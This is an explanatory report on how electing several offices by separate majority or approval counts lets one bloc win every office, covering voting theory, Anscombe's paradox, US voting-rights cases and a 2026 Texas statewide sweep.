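# Why separate majority votes for several offices can shut out minorities, and what changes when approval ballots are counted jointly

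## What does it mean to elect several offices separately?

Voters often fill several offices on the same day, usually with a separate count for each office. For example, a country might have 100 voters who directly elect five ministers, for health, education, finance, justice and transport. Two people stand for each ministry, one from a Green slate and one from an Orange slate. If 62 voters support every Green candidate and 38 support every Orange candidate, each count is 62 to 38, and the Green slate wins all five ministries.

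Each of the five results is what a two-way vote ought to give, but together they leave 38 voters without a single minister of their choice, although their proportional share would be 1.9 of the five ministries. A smaller majority would have had the same effect. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that a fixed group of 51% of voters who agree on everything gets its way in every decision, while the other 49% can at most break ties. Teh (2026) observes in *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* that when a group plans a week together by picking the most popular activity for each day, one majority may prevail every day and leave some participants with nothing they enjoy all week.

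### The model

There are k offices and n voters. Each office j has its own list of candidates, A_j, and nobody stands for two offices. Voter i submits an approval ballot B_i, an unranked set of any number of candidates the voter finds acceptable, from any of the lists. An outcome (w_1, ..., w_k) takes exactly one candidate from each list. In the example, k is 5, n is 100 and each list has two candidates, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible cabinets. A Green voter approves five candidates, one per ministry. A voter with no opinion about transport could leave that list blank, and a voter who liked both candidates for justice could approve both.

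Per-office counting gives each office to the candidate with the most approvals for it, regardless of the results for other offices. For office j, we count the ballots that include each name c on the list A_j, and the name with the highest count becomes the winner w_j. A fixed rule breaks ties. People often call this a majority vote, but the winner doesn't need a majority. If three candidates for transport get 40, 35 and 30 approvals, the one with 40 wins, even if fewer than half of the voters approved them.

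Let u_i be the number of winners whom voter i approves. Under per-office counting, every Green voter has u_i = 5 and every Orange voter has u_i = 0. The total over all voters is 62 × 5 = 310, out of a conceivable 500, and none of the other 31 cabinets reaches 310. In general, electing the candidate with the most approvals in each office gives the largest total, because the total is a sum with one term per office. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, calls this total the utilitarian welfare of an outcome, and it is the best argument for counting offices separately. But the total does not depend on how the approvals are distributed among voters, so it does not show whether a large part of the population sees none of its choices win, which Teh also notes can happen.

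A bloc here is a group of voters who all support the same candidate for each office, whether they share a party or religious community or simply happen to agree. A sweep occurs when one bloc's candidates win every office. A bloc of more than half the voters is certain to sweep if its members approve nobody else, but smaller and less unified groups can sweep too.

### Approval ballots and single-choice ballots

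On most real ballots, voters choose one candidate for each office. In *Election of Government Ministers*, Lashover, Weiss and colleagues (2022) asked 500 Israeli citizens to pick one preferred candidate from a list of four for each of 12 ministries. American general elections mostly work the same way. In the 2022 records that Chandak and colleagues collected from voting districts in Shasta County, California, ballots had 32 contests on average, and voters usually marked one choice in each, except for boards with several open seats.

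The model also covers single-choice ballots, which are approval ballots with one name per office. The difference between single-choice and approval ballots hardly matters with two candidates, but it can decide the office with three. Suppose two Greens stand for health, and 32 of the Green voters prefer one while 30 prefer the other. On single-choice ballots the Orange candidate wins with 38 votes. On approval ballots most Green voters would mark both Greens. If 60 of them do and the remaining two mark only the first, the counts are 62, 60 and 38, and a Green wins. *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods* (2016) has a similar example, in which a candidate who would beat a rival with 56% of the vote in a straight contest loses to that rival once a third person stands. Full rankings would also expose the problem, but it is impractical to ask a million voters to rank some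 twenty candidates, while approval ballots remain feasible.

So approval ballots fix vote-splitting within an office, but they don't help the Orange voters here, who have just lost the one ministry they had won because the majority was divided. Changing what voters may mark doesn't change how the count combines their marks, so the majority still wins every ministry.

Approval ballots record some information that single-choice ballots lose. A Green voter who finds the Orange candidate for transport acceptable can mark that on the ballot, and a count across all the offices can use it.

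### How this differs from electing a committee

Much of the theory of approval voting concerns a different task, electing a committee such as a city council, whose members all hold the same kind of seat. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) defines this setting as one in which all candidates stand on one list and any k of them may be elected. The candidate with the most approvals is the natural winner of a single seat, but there are many natural ways to fill several seats, as *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (2026) notes, and researchers have developed many rules for doing so.

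Candidates compete only within their own office, so an ordinary committee rule that elects k people from a single list of all the candidates can leave some offices unfilled. Teh makes this point for decisions spread over several rounds, where such a rule may pick several winners from one round and none from another. With ministries, it may elect three finance ministers and no health minister. The Israeli survey had twelve ministries with four candidates each, which allows 4^12, or about 17 million, complete governments. There are about 70 billion ways to pick any 12 of the same 48 people, so only about one selection in 4,150 fills every ministry. To fill offices, a committee rule must be modified to allow only one winner per office.

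A minority can also concentrate its votes in a committee election, which it cannot do when offices are elected separately. According to *A Generalization of the Minisum and Minimax Voting Methods*, the most common way to elect a committee is to give each voter one vote and seat the k candidates with the most votes. Suppose the 100 voters elect a council of five this way. The 38 Orange voters can give 19 votes to each of two candidates. Both are certain to win seats, because the 62 Green voters would need 76 votes to give four candidates 19 each. With separate offices, an Orange voter who gives up their vote for finance adds nothing to the Orange candidate for health, because that voter already had a full vote for health.

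The same contrast appears under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and the votes that a winner does not need pass to the voters' next choices. To find the usual quota for a seat, Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, divide the number of voters by one more than the number of seats, round down, and add one. With 100 voters and five seats the quota is 17, so the 38 Orange voters fill two quotas and can secure two seats. If the five offices are elected separately, the quota in each contest is 51, and the Orange voters fall short in all five. Flanigan and Volić report that when Portland, Oregon, elected its city council by the single transferable vote in 2024, no bloc of like-minded voters could sweep the results in any district.

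Agreement within a group is also measured differently, by the number of offices for which the members share a candidate. In a committee election, a large enough group with three favourites in common may claim three seats. If all three are candidates for health minister, the group can win at most one office with them. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the two measures can differ by turning a committee election with k seats into k rounds with the same ballots in each. A group with one candidate in common could demand at most one seat in the committee election, but it agrees in all k rounds, so its claim can be substantial if it is large. Proofs about committees therefore do not carry over automatically, and Elkind and colleagues had to prove several of their results from scratch.

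### Where the problem comes from

Voters seldom choose a government directly. A parliament or a president forms it, and the ministers are not directly accountable to the people, either individually or as a group. Most American states are a partial exception, since they elect an attorney general and several other executive officers. In *Electing the Executive Branch*, Shapiro and Talmon (2020) asked how voters could elect the members of a government themselves and still get a proportional result. They introduced the model of k offices, disjoint candidate lists and approval ballots, and warned that a simple majority vote for each office might disregard minority preferences altogether. They proposed counting all the offices together, with a rule that lowers a ballot's weight as its choices win offices.

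They also suggested a more modest use, in which a party that practises direct democracy and joins a coalition government could let its members elect its ministers. A first trial seems likelier here, since a party can change its procedures more easily than a country can change its constitution. Rutvik Page joined the project, and the last revision (Shapiro, Talmon and Page, 2021) dates from September 2021.

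Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2017) study a more general problem in *Fair Public Decision Making*. A group faces several issues and must choose exactly one alternative for each. Each participant assigns a number to every alternative, and a participant's total value is the sum of the numbers they gave to the chosen alternatives. In their example, Alice wants Italian food and Bob wants Indian. One of them must be disappointed at dinner, but if they also see a film afterwards, Bob may accept the Italian restaurant in return for choosing the film. An election for several offices is the special case in which the issues are offices and every value is 1 (approved) or 0 (not approved).

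Conitzer and colleagues' standards of fairness protect individuals, which works poorly for an electorate. The basic standard entitles each of n participants to 1/n of what that person would get as dictator. For Alice and Bob, with two decisions, this is one decision each. For an Orange voter among 100, with five ministries, it is a twentieth of one ministry. Since no rule can always meet this standard, Conitzer and colleagues relax it to require only that each participant could reach the fair share if one issue were changed. The Green sweep easily passes that test, because one Orange minister would lift every Orange voter from 0 to 1, far above 0.05. They note that their notions are most interesting when there are at least as many issues as participants. In a public election the voters vastly outnumber the offices, so a useful guarantee has to protect groups.

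Work on repeated decisions supplies guarantees of that sort. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) introduced rules that take earlier decisions into account, so that a minority that keeps losing can gain proportional influence over time. *Justified Representation for Perpetual Voting* (Bulteau, Hazon and colleagues) adapted group guarantees from committee elections to this setting. Chandak and colleagues let the alternatives change from round to round, which makes their model the same as the one for offices, with a round in place of each office. However, Elkind, Obraztsova and Teh (2023) complain in *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* that models of voting over several periods differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

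Electing several offices at once has an advantage over deciding questions in successive rounds. A body that votes month by month has to settle each question before it knows how people will vote on the next. When voters elect five ministers at once, all the ballots are available before the count begins, so a voting rule can fill the offices in any order or compare whole cabinets.

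## When does a majority win every office?

The Green slate won all five ministries because 62 of the 100 voters agreed on every one. More generally, suppose s of the n voters approve only candidate a_j for office j. If s is more than n/2, a_j wins the office however the other voters vote.

Candidate a_j has at least s approvals, while any rival has at most n − s, because nobody in the group approved a rival. Since s is more than half of n, a_j beats every rival outright. With 100 voters and a group of 51, no rival can get more than 49 approvals, however the other 49 vote. A group of exactly half would not be enough, because the other 50 voters could all approve the same rival and force a tie.

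If the same s voters do this in every office, then by the same argument their candidates win all k offices. A voter who approves none of those candidates ends with u_i = 0. With a 51 to 49 split and five ministries, a proportional share for the 49 would be 2.45 ministries, but they get none. With twelve ministries their share would be 5.88, and they still get none. Skowron and Górecki (2022), in *Proportional Public Decisions*, use the same split for a series of yes/no decisions and call the result unfair. They want about 49% of the decisions to go the way the 49% prefer.

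The result depends on the group's members approving nobody else. If two Greens stand for health and all 51 Green voters approve both, the two tie at 51 and the 49 other voters can decide between them. Chandak and colleagues describe this tie-breaking role for the minority. It doesn't help an Orange candidate, who still has only 49 approvals.

### Three or more blocs

Without a majority bloc, no slate is certain to win every office, but one still can. Suppose 40 voters support the Green slate, 35 the Orange slate and 25 a new Violet slate, and each voter approves only their own side's candidates. Green then wins every office, and the other 60 voters elect nobody. Even 34 voters can win every office against two blocs of 33, and with ten blocs, 11 voters can do so if no other bloc has more than 10.

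Under separate counts, a minority of 49 has no remedy, but the 60 voters here do. If the Orange and Violet voters agreed on one candidate for each office, they would win every office by 60 to 40. Coordinating is difficult for them, and a runoff makes it easier.

In a runoff, the two leading candidates meet in a second round if nobody has won more than half of the votes in the first. Here Green meets Orange in every office, and the 25 Violet voters decide. Orange needs at least 16 of them to win 51 to 49. If all 25 vote for Orange each time, Orange wins every office 60 to 40 instead of Green. A runoff therefore prevents 40 voters from winning against a united opposition of 60, but one side still wins every office if the Violet voters lean the same way each time. Green and Orange split the offices only if enough Violet voters back Orange for some offices but not for others. In either case no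 Violet candidate reaches the second round, although a proportional share for 25 voters would be 1.25 ministries.

Approval ballots can produce the same reversal in a single round. If six Violet voters also approve the Orange candidate, and none approves the Green one, Orange wins by 41 to 40.

### When majority voters also approve the other candidate

Approvals across bloc lines can also defeat a majority. Suppose a share m of the voters, more than half, all approve candidate a, and the remaining 1 − m approve only candidate b. A fraction x of the majority approves b as well. Candidate a then has m of the possible approvals and candidate b has (1 − m) + xm, so b wins if

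(1 − m) + xm > m, that is, x > (2m − 1)/m.

The majority's lead over the minority, as a share of the electorate, is 2m − 1. The minority candidate wins when the share of voters who approve both candidates is larger than this lead. In the example the lead is 62 − 38 = 24, so an Orange candidate for transport needs 25 Green voters to mark both names, and then wins 63 to 62.

| Majority's share of the voters | Lead over the minority | Part of the majority that must also approve b (more than) |
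|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2 points | 3.9% |
| 55% | 10 points | 18.2% |
| 60% | 20 points | 33.3% |
| 62% | 24 points | 38.7% |
| 75% | 50 points | 66.7% |

A bloc of 51% therefore wins every office only if, in each one, at least 96% of its members withhold their approval from the other side. A bloc of 60% can still win when almost a third of its members approve both candidates.

The formula assumes that no minority voter approves a, which favors the minority. If a fraction y of the minority also approves a, b wins when xm > (2m − 1) + y(1 − m). With a tenth of the minority approving a, the share of a 51% majority that must approve b rises from 3.9% to 13.5%. If both sides cross over at the same rate, a's lead is (2m − 1)(1 − x), so a wins unless everyone approves both candidates. The minority therefore wins an office only when the share of the majority that approves its candidate is clearly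 larger than the share of the minority that approves the majority's candidate.

On single-choice ballots, a Green voter can support the Orange candidate for transport only by abandoning the Green one. Each switch closes the gap by two votes, so 13 switches turn a 62 to 38 Green win into a 49 to 51 loss. On approval ballots more voters would have to act, but they could still approve the Green candidate.

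When majority voters also approve a minority candidate, they help the minority only in that candidate's office. A minority with one widely liked candidate may therefore win that office and lose the other four. Majority voters may also withhold the second approval if they think it could make their own candidate lose.

### Majorities made of different people

The argument at the start of this section guarantees the result in each office separately. It leaves a fixed group with nothing only if the same people form the winning majority for every office. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, points out that a unique majority has to exist only when there is a single question with two options. With several questions, there are usually several majorities, although in everyday talk about politics "the majority" often means one identifiable group.

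If 100 voters fill two offices, each by 51 to 49, at least two voters are on the winning side both times, because any two majorities overlap. If exactly two are, nobody loses twice. The overlap can also be complete, so that the same 51 voters win both offices and the other 49 lose both. Miller uses the sociological terms crosscutting, for preferences on two issues that are unrelated, and reinforcing, for when the smaller majority lies wholly inside the larger. With crosscutting preferences, about 26 voters win both offices, 24 lose both and the other 50 win one each.

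The difference between unrelated and aligned preferences grows with the number of offices. If five offices each split 51 to 49 and preferences are unrelated, 0.49^5 of voters, or about 2.8%, lose all five. If preferences are perfectly aligned, 49% do. Both electorates produce the same five results and the same total of 255 approvals for winners per 100 voters, so telling them apart requires the ballots themselves or other evidence of how closely voters' choices are correlated across offices.

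However, a majority can still win every office when many of its voters sometimes prefer the other side. If a different ten of the 62 Green voters prefer the Orange candidate in each ministry, the Green slate still wins all five by 52 to 48. Fifty Green voters lose one ministry each, while the 38 Orange voters lose all five. Only 12 voters agree with the whole Green slate. So a minority can end up with nothing even when no large bloc supports the whole winning slate, provided that the minority is unified and the defections from the other side are too few or too scattered to change any result.

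### Anscombe's paradox

When different voters form the majority on different issues, most voters can be on the losing side of most issues. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe first pointed this out in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three yes/no issues.

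| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues on the winning side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Result | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | yes, 3 to 2 | |

Yes wins every issue, yet voters 1, 2 and 3, who are a majority, each lose two of the three issues. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, read the same ballots as an election for three government seats between two parties. If people vote seat by seat, the "yes" party takes all three. If they vote once for a whole government, each choosing the party they prefer for more seats, the "no" party wins 3 to 2.

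Miller finds the result less surprising once one looks at who makes up each majority. Voters 1, 4 and 5 carry the first issue, voters 2, 4 and 5 the second, and voters 3, 4 and 5 the third. Voters 4 and 5 are in all three majorities, joined by a different voter each time. In this report's terms, they are a 40% bloc that wins all three two-way contests, with no third candidate to split the opposition.

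Constantinescu and Wattenhofer extend the example to any number t of issues. Of 2t − 1 voters, t − 1 say yes to everything, and each of the other t says yes to a single, different issue. Yes gets (t − 1) + 1 = t votes on every issue, which is a majority of one. With five offices, four of the nine voters win all five offices and the other five win one each. With twelve offices, 12 of the 23 voters win only one office each. The voters who win only one office are always just over half, and as t grows, each one's share of the offices shrinks towards zero.

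In two-way contests, a majority of voters cannot lose every office, because anyone who does is on the losing side of the first contest, and that side has fewer than half the votes. Just under half the voters can still lose every office, and more than half can lose most of them.

Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité aux paradoxes d'Anscombe*, calculated how often this pattern occurs in a model where every possible distribution of voters over the different ballots is equally likely. With three issues, the frequency approaches 3.125% as the electorate grows. Simulations with 99 voters gave about 1.8% for five issues, 0.8% for seven and 0.16% for eleven. Even numbers of issues gave far lower figures, because voters who win exactly half of the issues do not count as frustrated. These frequencies are small, but the model has no parties, and real voters' choices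 for different offices tend to be correlated. When one party has a strong enough majority, the paradox disappears because most voters get their choice for every office, and the minority wins none.

### Wagner's rule of three-fourths

Anscombe's paradox occurs when a majority of voters lose on most issues. Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, proved that it cannot occur if the winning sides contain on average at least three-quarters of the voters.

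The proof counts in two ways how many times voters are on the winning side. Let there be n voters and k two-way contests. If the winning side contains on average a share v of the voters, the total is vnk. For the second count, suppose that more than half of the voters lose more than half of the contests. Each of them is on the winning side fewer than k/2 times, and each of the others, who number fewer than n/2, is on it at most k times. The total is then below (n/2)(k/2) + (n/2)k = (3/4)nk, so v is less than three-quarters. Therefore, if v is at least three-quarters, at most half of the voters lose more than half of the contests.

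In the five-voter example v is only three-fifths, so the rule doesn't apply. The bound is tight. With 101 voters and 101 contests, 50 voters can win every contest while the other 51 win 50 each, their wins spread as evenly as possible across the contests. The winning sides then average about 74.5% of the voters, but the 51 voters, a majority, each lose 51 contests.

In *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984), Wagner generalised the rule. If the winning sides average at least a share 1 − αβ of the voters, at most a share β of the voters can lose more than a share α of the contests. Setting α and β to one half gives the three-fourths rule. If the winning sides average 90%, at most a fifth of the voters can lose more than half of the contests. Baharav and colleagues extended the three-fourths rule to voters who care more about some issues than others, weighting each vote by the importance the voter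 attaches to the issue.

Wagner's condition is a poor test for a permanent minority. If the same 75% of voters outvote the other 25% for every office, the average winning side is exactly three-quarters, so Anscombe's paradox cannot occur, yet the 25% win no offices. The condition can also fail without the paradox, as when the same 51% of voters win every office.

A different condition, which Constantinescu and Wattenhofer credit to Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé, limits how far voters may disagree. Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41.4% (√2 − 1) of the issues. This condition does prevent exclusion. In two-way contests the average voter is on the winning side at least half the time, so at least one voter must win that often. Anyone who lost every contest would differ from that voter on at least half of the issues, which the condition forbids. But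 the condition is very demanding, since with five ministries no two voters could disagree about more than two of them.

### What counting each office separately does well

The case for separate counts begins with a theorem about choosing between two options, which Kenneth May proved in 1952 and Miller describes. It shows that simple majority voting is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never lets a vote for an option hurt it, and leaves a tie only where changing any one vote would break it. Someone who accepts these four conditions can't object to any single result in a Green sweep, only to the five results taken together.

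Separate counts can also be justified when voters compare whole cabinets. Suppose that each office has two candidates and that voters prefer whichever cabinet contains more of their choices. Baharav and colleagues show that any cabinet that can survive a vote against every other must have the majority's choice in each office. If it had the minority's choice in some office, a majority would prefer the cabinet that differed only in having the majority's choice there. But there may be no unbeatable cabinet. In the five-voter example, the only possibility is three yeses, which loses to three noes.

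The most general advantage of separate majority votes remains that they produce the largest possible total of approvals. For yes/no questions, *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) measures an outcome by the share of all individual opinions that match it. Deciding each question by majority gives the highest possible share, which equals the average size of the winning majorities. In the five-voter example, answering yes to all three questions matches 9 of the 15 opinions and answering no to all three matches 6, even though most of the voters prefer three noes.

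Matching slightly fewer opinions overall can leave far fewer voters dissatisfied. In an example from Fritsch and Wattenhofer, nine voters decide seven questions. Deciding each question by majority matches 39 of the 63 opinions, but only four voters get their way on more than half of the questions. Reversing the first two decisions lowers the total to 37, but eight voters then get their way on more than half.

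When voters form two fixed blocs, giving the minority an office lowers the total number of approvals. Replacing one Green minister with the Orange candidate swaps a minister whom 62 voters approved for one whom 38 approved, so the total falls by 24, from 310 to 286. Any counting method that gives the Orange voters a ministry lowers the total by at least that much.

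## Where has this happened in real elections?

Burke County, in rural Georgia, once had almost the same numbers as the Green and Orange slates. Its voters elected five county commissioners, each in a separate countywide contest that required a majority. In 1978, 38% of registered voters were Black, and no Black candidate had ever won a seat. One side has also won everything in elections for statewide offices, and in a national parliament that fills its cabinet one seat at a time. A court examined whether people in Burke County voted as blocs, but the evidence of bloc voting in the other cases is sometimes much thinner.

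### Numbered posts in American cities and counties

Many American cities, counties and school boards hold at-large elections, in which the whole electorate votes on every seat. The Equal Justice Initiative, in *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026), describes how Southern states that could no longer deny Black citizens the ballot used at-large elections and electoral maps to weaken their votes.

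If all the candidates stand on one list, each voter usually has as many votes as there are seats, and the candidates with the most votes win. A minority can then try single-shot voting, in which its members all vote for one candidate and leave their other votes unused. In an example from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which the Supreme Court later quoted, a town of 600 white and 400 Black voters elects four council members, and each voter has four votes. Eight white candidates share the white vote about equally, so each gets about 600 × 4 / 8 = 300 votes. The only Black candidate gets one vote from each Black voter, 400 in total, and wins a seat.

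The tactic works only because the white voters are divided. If they agree on four candidates, each of the four gets 600 votes and the Black candidate comes fifth. They can win every seat without much discipline, because their four candidates need only 401 votes each. That takes 1,604 of the 2,400 white votes, so almost a third can be wasted. When each voter had only one vote, the 38 Orange voters could be sure of two of the five council seats, but they lose that guarantee when every voter has a vote for every seat.

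Numbered posts (some states call them places) turn the four seats into four separate contests. Each candidate files for one post, and each voter has one vote per post. As with the ministries, leaving one post blank doesn't help a candidate for another post. The Black candidate can still win if two white candidates for the same post split the white vote, but a majority requirement prevents that too, by forcing a runoff against one white opponent.

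| Rule for the town of 600 and 400 | How white voters divide | Result for the Black candidate |
|---|---|---|
| One list, four votes each | Evenly among eight candidates | Wins a seat, 400 to 300 |
| One list, four votes each | All for the same four candidates | Loses, 400 to 600 |
| Numbered post, most votes wins | Evenly between two candidates | Wins the post, 400 to 300 |
| Numbered post, majority required | Evenly between two, then united in the runoff | Loses, 400 to 600 |

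Staggered terms can have a similar effect without any posts. A council that fills one seat a year holds a single-winner contest every time.

### What the courts said

The Supreme Court considered these devices together in *City of Rome v. United States* (1980). Black residents were about 23% of the population of Rome, Georgia. In 1966 the state legislature replaced plurality elections for the city commission and the school board with numbered posts, a majority requirement and staggered terms. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before they changed their election rules, and the Attorney General refused to approve these changes.

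The Court upheld the refusal by 6 to 3. It accepted the trial court's findings that Rome's voters divided along racial lines and that a Black candidate had a fair chance under the old rules if white voters split and Black voters used single-shot voting. Under the new rules, such a candidate could finish first and then have to face one white opponent in a runoff. This had happened in 1970 to the Rev. Clyde Hill, a Black candidate for the school board.

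Burke County had elected its commissioners at large since 1911, so Section 5, which covered only recent changes, did not apply. Its Black residents sued under the Constitution and had to prove discriminatory intent. In *City of Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), a case about three separately elected city commissioners in Alabama, the Court had rejected a challenge for lack of proof that the city meant to discriminate.

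The Burke County plaintiffs won in *Rogers v. Lodge* (1982), where the Court upheld, again by 6 to 3, a finding that officials had kept the at-large system to exclude Black residents. The Court noted that making candidates run for specific seats prevents a cohesive group from concentrating on a single candidate. It also noted that a political majority can win every seat in an at-large election, shutting out a racial, ethnic, economic or political minority that might win several seats if the same area were divided into districts.

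Also in 1982, Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Section 2, which applies nationwide, prohibits voting discrimination based on race, color or membership in a language minority (Bomboy, *The Supreme Court's Callais decision sets new framework for racial gerrymandering*, 2026). After the amendment, plaintiffs could win by showing that a rule resulted in unequal opportunity, whatever its purpose. Congress added that the section creates no right to seats in proportion to population.

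*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), a case about multi-member legislative districts in North Carolina, turned the amended text into a test. Plaintiffs had to show that

- the minority is large enough and lives close enough together to form a majority in a single-member district;
- its members are politically cohesive;
- the white majority votes sufficiently as a bloc that it usually defeats the minority's preferred candidates.

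A court then considered all the circumstances, including the local history of discrimination and the use of majority requirements or rules against single-shot voting.

The conditions about cohesion and bloc voting are close to the conditions for a sweep, but showing that they hold takes evidence about voters as well as results. In *Gingles*, an expert analyzed 53 primary and general elections with Black candidates. In the primaries, an average of about 82% of white voters voted for no Black candidate. In general elections, about two-thirds of white voters did not vote for a Black candidate even after the candidate had won the Democratic primary. Black voters supported Black candidates by large majorities.

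These were not perfect blocs, and such voting did not always lead to exclusion. In the Durham district, where a little over a third of residents were Black, a Black candidate had won one of the three seats in every election since 1973. The Court found no violation there but upheld the findings against the other districts still in dispute.

### Section 2 after *Callais*

Both federal protections are now much weaker. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed federal approval under Section 5, so a city like Rome could make its 1966 changes today without that approval. Section 2 lost much of its force on April 29, 2026, when the Court struck down Louisiana's congressional map by a 6 to 3 vote in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

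Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black district. According to *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court held that the Voting Rights Act did not require that district. Complying with the Act therefore could not justify the state's use of race in drawing it, and the map was an unconstitutional gerrymander.

The Court left Section 2 in place, but according to NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026), the decision "all but guts" the Act. Pamela Karlan, a law professor at Stanford, argues in Just Security that it reduced Section 2 to a ban on purposeful vote dilution, which the Constitution already prohibits. If she is right, residents who challenge numbered posts must prove what officials intended, much as the Burke County plaintiffs had to. Intent is harder to prove than voting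 patterns, especially when a rule is decades old.

*Callais* has already affected elections for separate seats outside Congress. Black voters in Mississippi had won a vote-dilution case over how the state elects its supreme court, and special elections under new maps were to follow. Bedillion (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* that the ruling wiped out this victory. An election-law scholar quoted in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) thinks the midterm results softened the political impact of *Callais* but not its long-term consequences for minority representation.

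*The Supreme Court has left limited alternatives for protecting minority voting rights* (Wang, 2026) lists state voting rights acts among the few remaining protections. California's act targets at-large elections and does not require a minority to be concentrated enough to form a majority in a district. In a 2023 case about Santa Monica, the state's supreme court told judges to ask whether the minority could elect its candidate under some other lawful system, such as districts, limited voting, cumulative voting or ranked-choice voting.

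### What districts, limited voting and cumulative voting changed

The usual remedy was to divide the city or county into single-member districts. The trial court in the Burke County case ordered five districts, and voters in one of them elected Herman Lodge, a plaintiff for whom the case is named. Districts help only where members of a minority live close together, which is why compactness is part of the *Gingles* test.

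Two other remedies keep a single electorate. Under limited voting, each voter has fewer votes than there are seats. Suppose there are k seats and each voter has v votes, at most one per candidate. A minority with a share m of the electorate gives all its support to one candidate. To shut that candidate out, the majority must lift k others above m, and it has v(1 − m) votes for this. It cannot do so when

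km > v(1 − m), that is, m > v/(v + k).

With four seats and four votes per voter, the threshold is one half, so a minority has no guarantee of a seat. The threshold falls to 42.9% with three votes, 33.3% with two, and 20% with one. The 400 Black voters in the Commission's town would be sure of a seat if everyone had two votes, but not if everyone had three. Cumulative voting gives each voter as many votes as there are seats and lets them cast several for the same candidate. This lowers the threshold to 1/(k + 1) for k seats, or 20% for four.

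In Alabama, a federal judge found in *Dillard v. Crenshaw County* (1986) that the state legislature had imposed numbered posts on local elections to defeat single-shot voting by Black voters. Most of the local governments that settled related claims moved to districts, some small towns chose limited voting, and Chilton County adopted cumulative voting for its seven-member commission. In Chilton County's first cumulative election, in 1988, a Black candidate, Bobby Agee, won a seat with more votes than anyone else. Black residents were only a little over a tenth of the county's population, just below the 12.5% that would have guaranteed a seat. But Black voters could each give all seven votes to one candidate, while white voters spread theirs over many.

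All of these remedies require several seats of the same kind, so they cannot help a minority that loses the separate races for attorney general and treasurer.

### Texas: a sweep that changed sides

Texas elects its governor, lieutenant governor, attorney general, comptroller, land commissioner and agriculture commissioner separately, along with three railroad commissioners (who regulate oil and gas) and the judges of its highest courts, who run for numbered places. According to *Texas turns blue* (Rahman 2026), the last Democratic statewide victory before 2026 was in 1994, when Bob Bullock won re-election as lieutenant governor. Republicans won every statewide contest in the fifteen regular general elections from 1996 to 2024.

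Democrats won none of the offices, although their share of the vote was never small. Their candidate for lieutenant governor got 46.0% in 2002. Their candidates for governor got 38.9% in 2014, a very poor year for the party, and 42.5% in 2018, on the same day that Beto O'Rourke got 48.3% for the U.S. Senate. A proportional share would have been two or more of every five offices.

On November 3, 2026, the same rule produced the opposite result. Democrats won the U.S. Senate seat, all seven executive offices on the ballot and all ten judicial contests, 18 in all (Drusch, *Meet the 18 Democrats who swept into Texas' statewide leadership*, 2026). The table compares the six executive offices that were on the ballot in both 2022 and 2026.

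| Office | Democrat, 2022 (lost) | Democrat, 2026 (won) | Republican, 2026 (lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 43.86% | 52.82% | 45.68% |
| Lieutenant governor | 43.48% | 51.73% | 45.63% |
| Attorney general | 43.66% | 52.38% | 45.93% |
| Comptroller | 40.95% | 51.30% | 46.15% |
| Land commissioner | 42.15% | 51.45% | 46.95% |
| Agriculture commissioner | 43.67% | 51.30% | 46.65% |

A gain of 7.6 to 10.4 points moved all six offices from one party to the other. The losing Republicans averaged 46.6% across the Senate race, the seven executive contests and the seven contests for the two highest courts. The same share of 18 offices would be about eight.

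The totals suggest that votes mostly moved as a bloc. The results for six offices with different candidates shifted in the same direction by similar amounts, which is hard to explain unless most voters were choosing by party. Until 2020, Texas ballots also let voters choose a party's whole slate with one mark, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters in the largest counties did so.

But some voters did not support their party's whole slate. James Talarico won the Senate race in 2026 with 5,447,080 votes, and Okey Anyiam won a seat on the Court of Criminal Appeals with 4,839,230, which was 50.03%. So at least 607,850 people, about 6% of those who voted in the Senate race, chose Talarico but not Anyiam. Some may have left the judicial contest blank. These voters narrowed that contest without changing its winner. Vote totals cannot show how many people supported all 18 Democrats.

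In *Lopez v. Abbott* (2018), Latino voters challenged the statewide election of Texas's two highest courts under Section 2. The federal judge agreed that Latino voters were cohesive and that their candidates usually lost, but ruled for the state because partisanship explained the defeats better than race did. Section 2 protects racial and language minorities, so a party that wins 46% of the vote but no seats has no claim under it.

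Staggered terms limited the turnover on Texas's two highest courts in 2026. Only four of the nine seats on the Texas Supreme Court were on the ballot, so Republicans, who had held all nine, kept a 5 to 4 majority. They also kept six of nine seats on the Court of Criminal Appeals. Terms on the new Fifteenth Court of Appeals are not staggered, and Democrats defeated all three of its Republican judges on one day (Morgan 2026, *Democrats Sweep Statewide Judicial Races*). In a city with a single list of candidates, staggering takes away the chance for single-shot voting. Texas judges already run for separate places, so staggering does not disadvantage the minority any further, and it delays a complete change of control.

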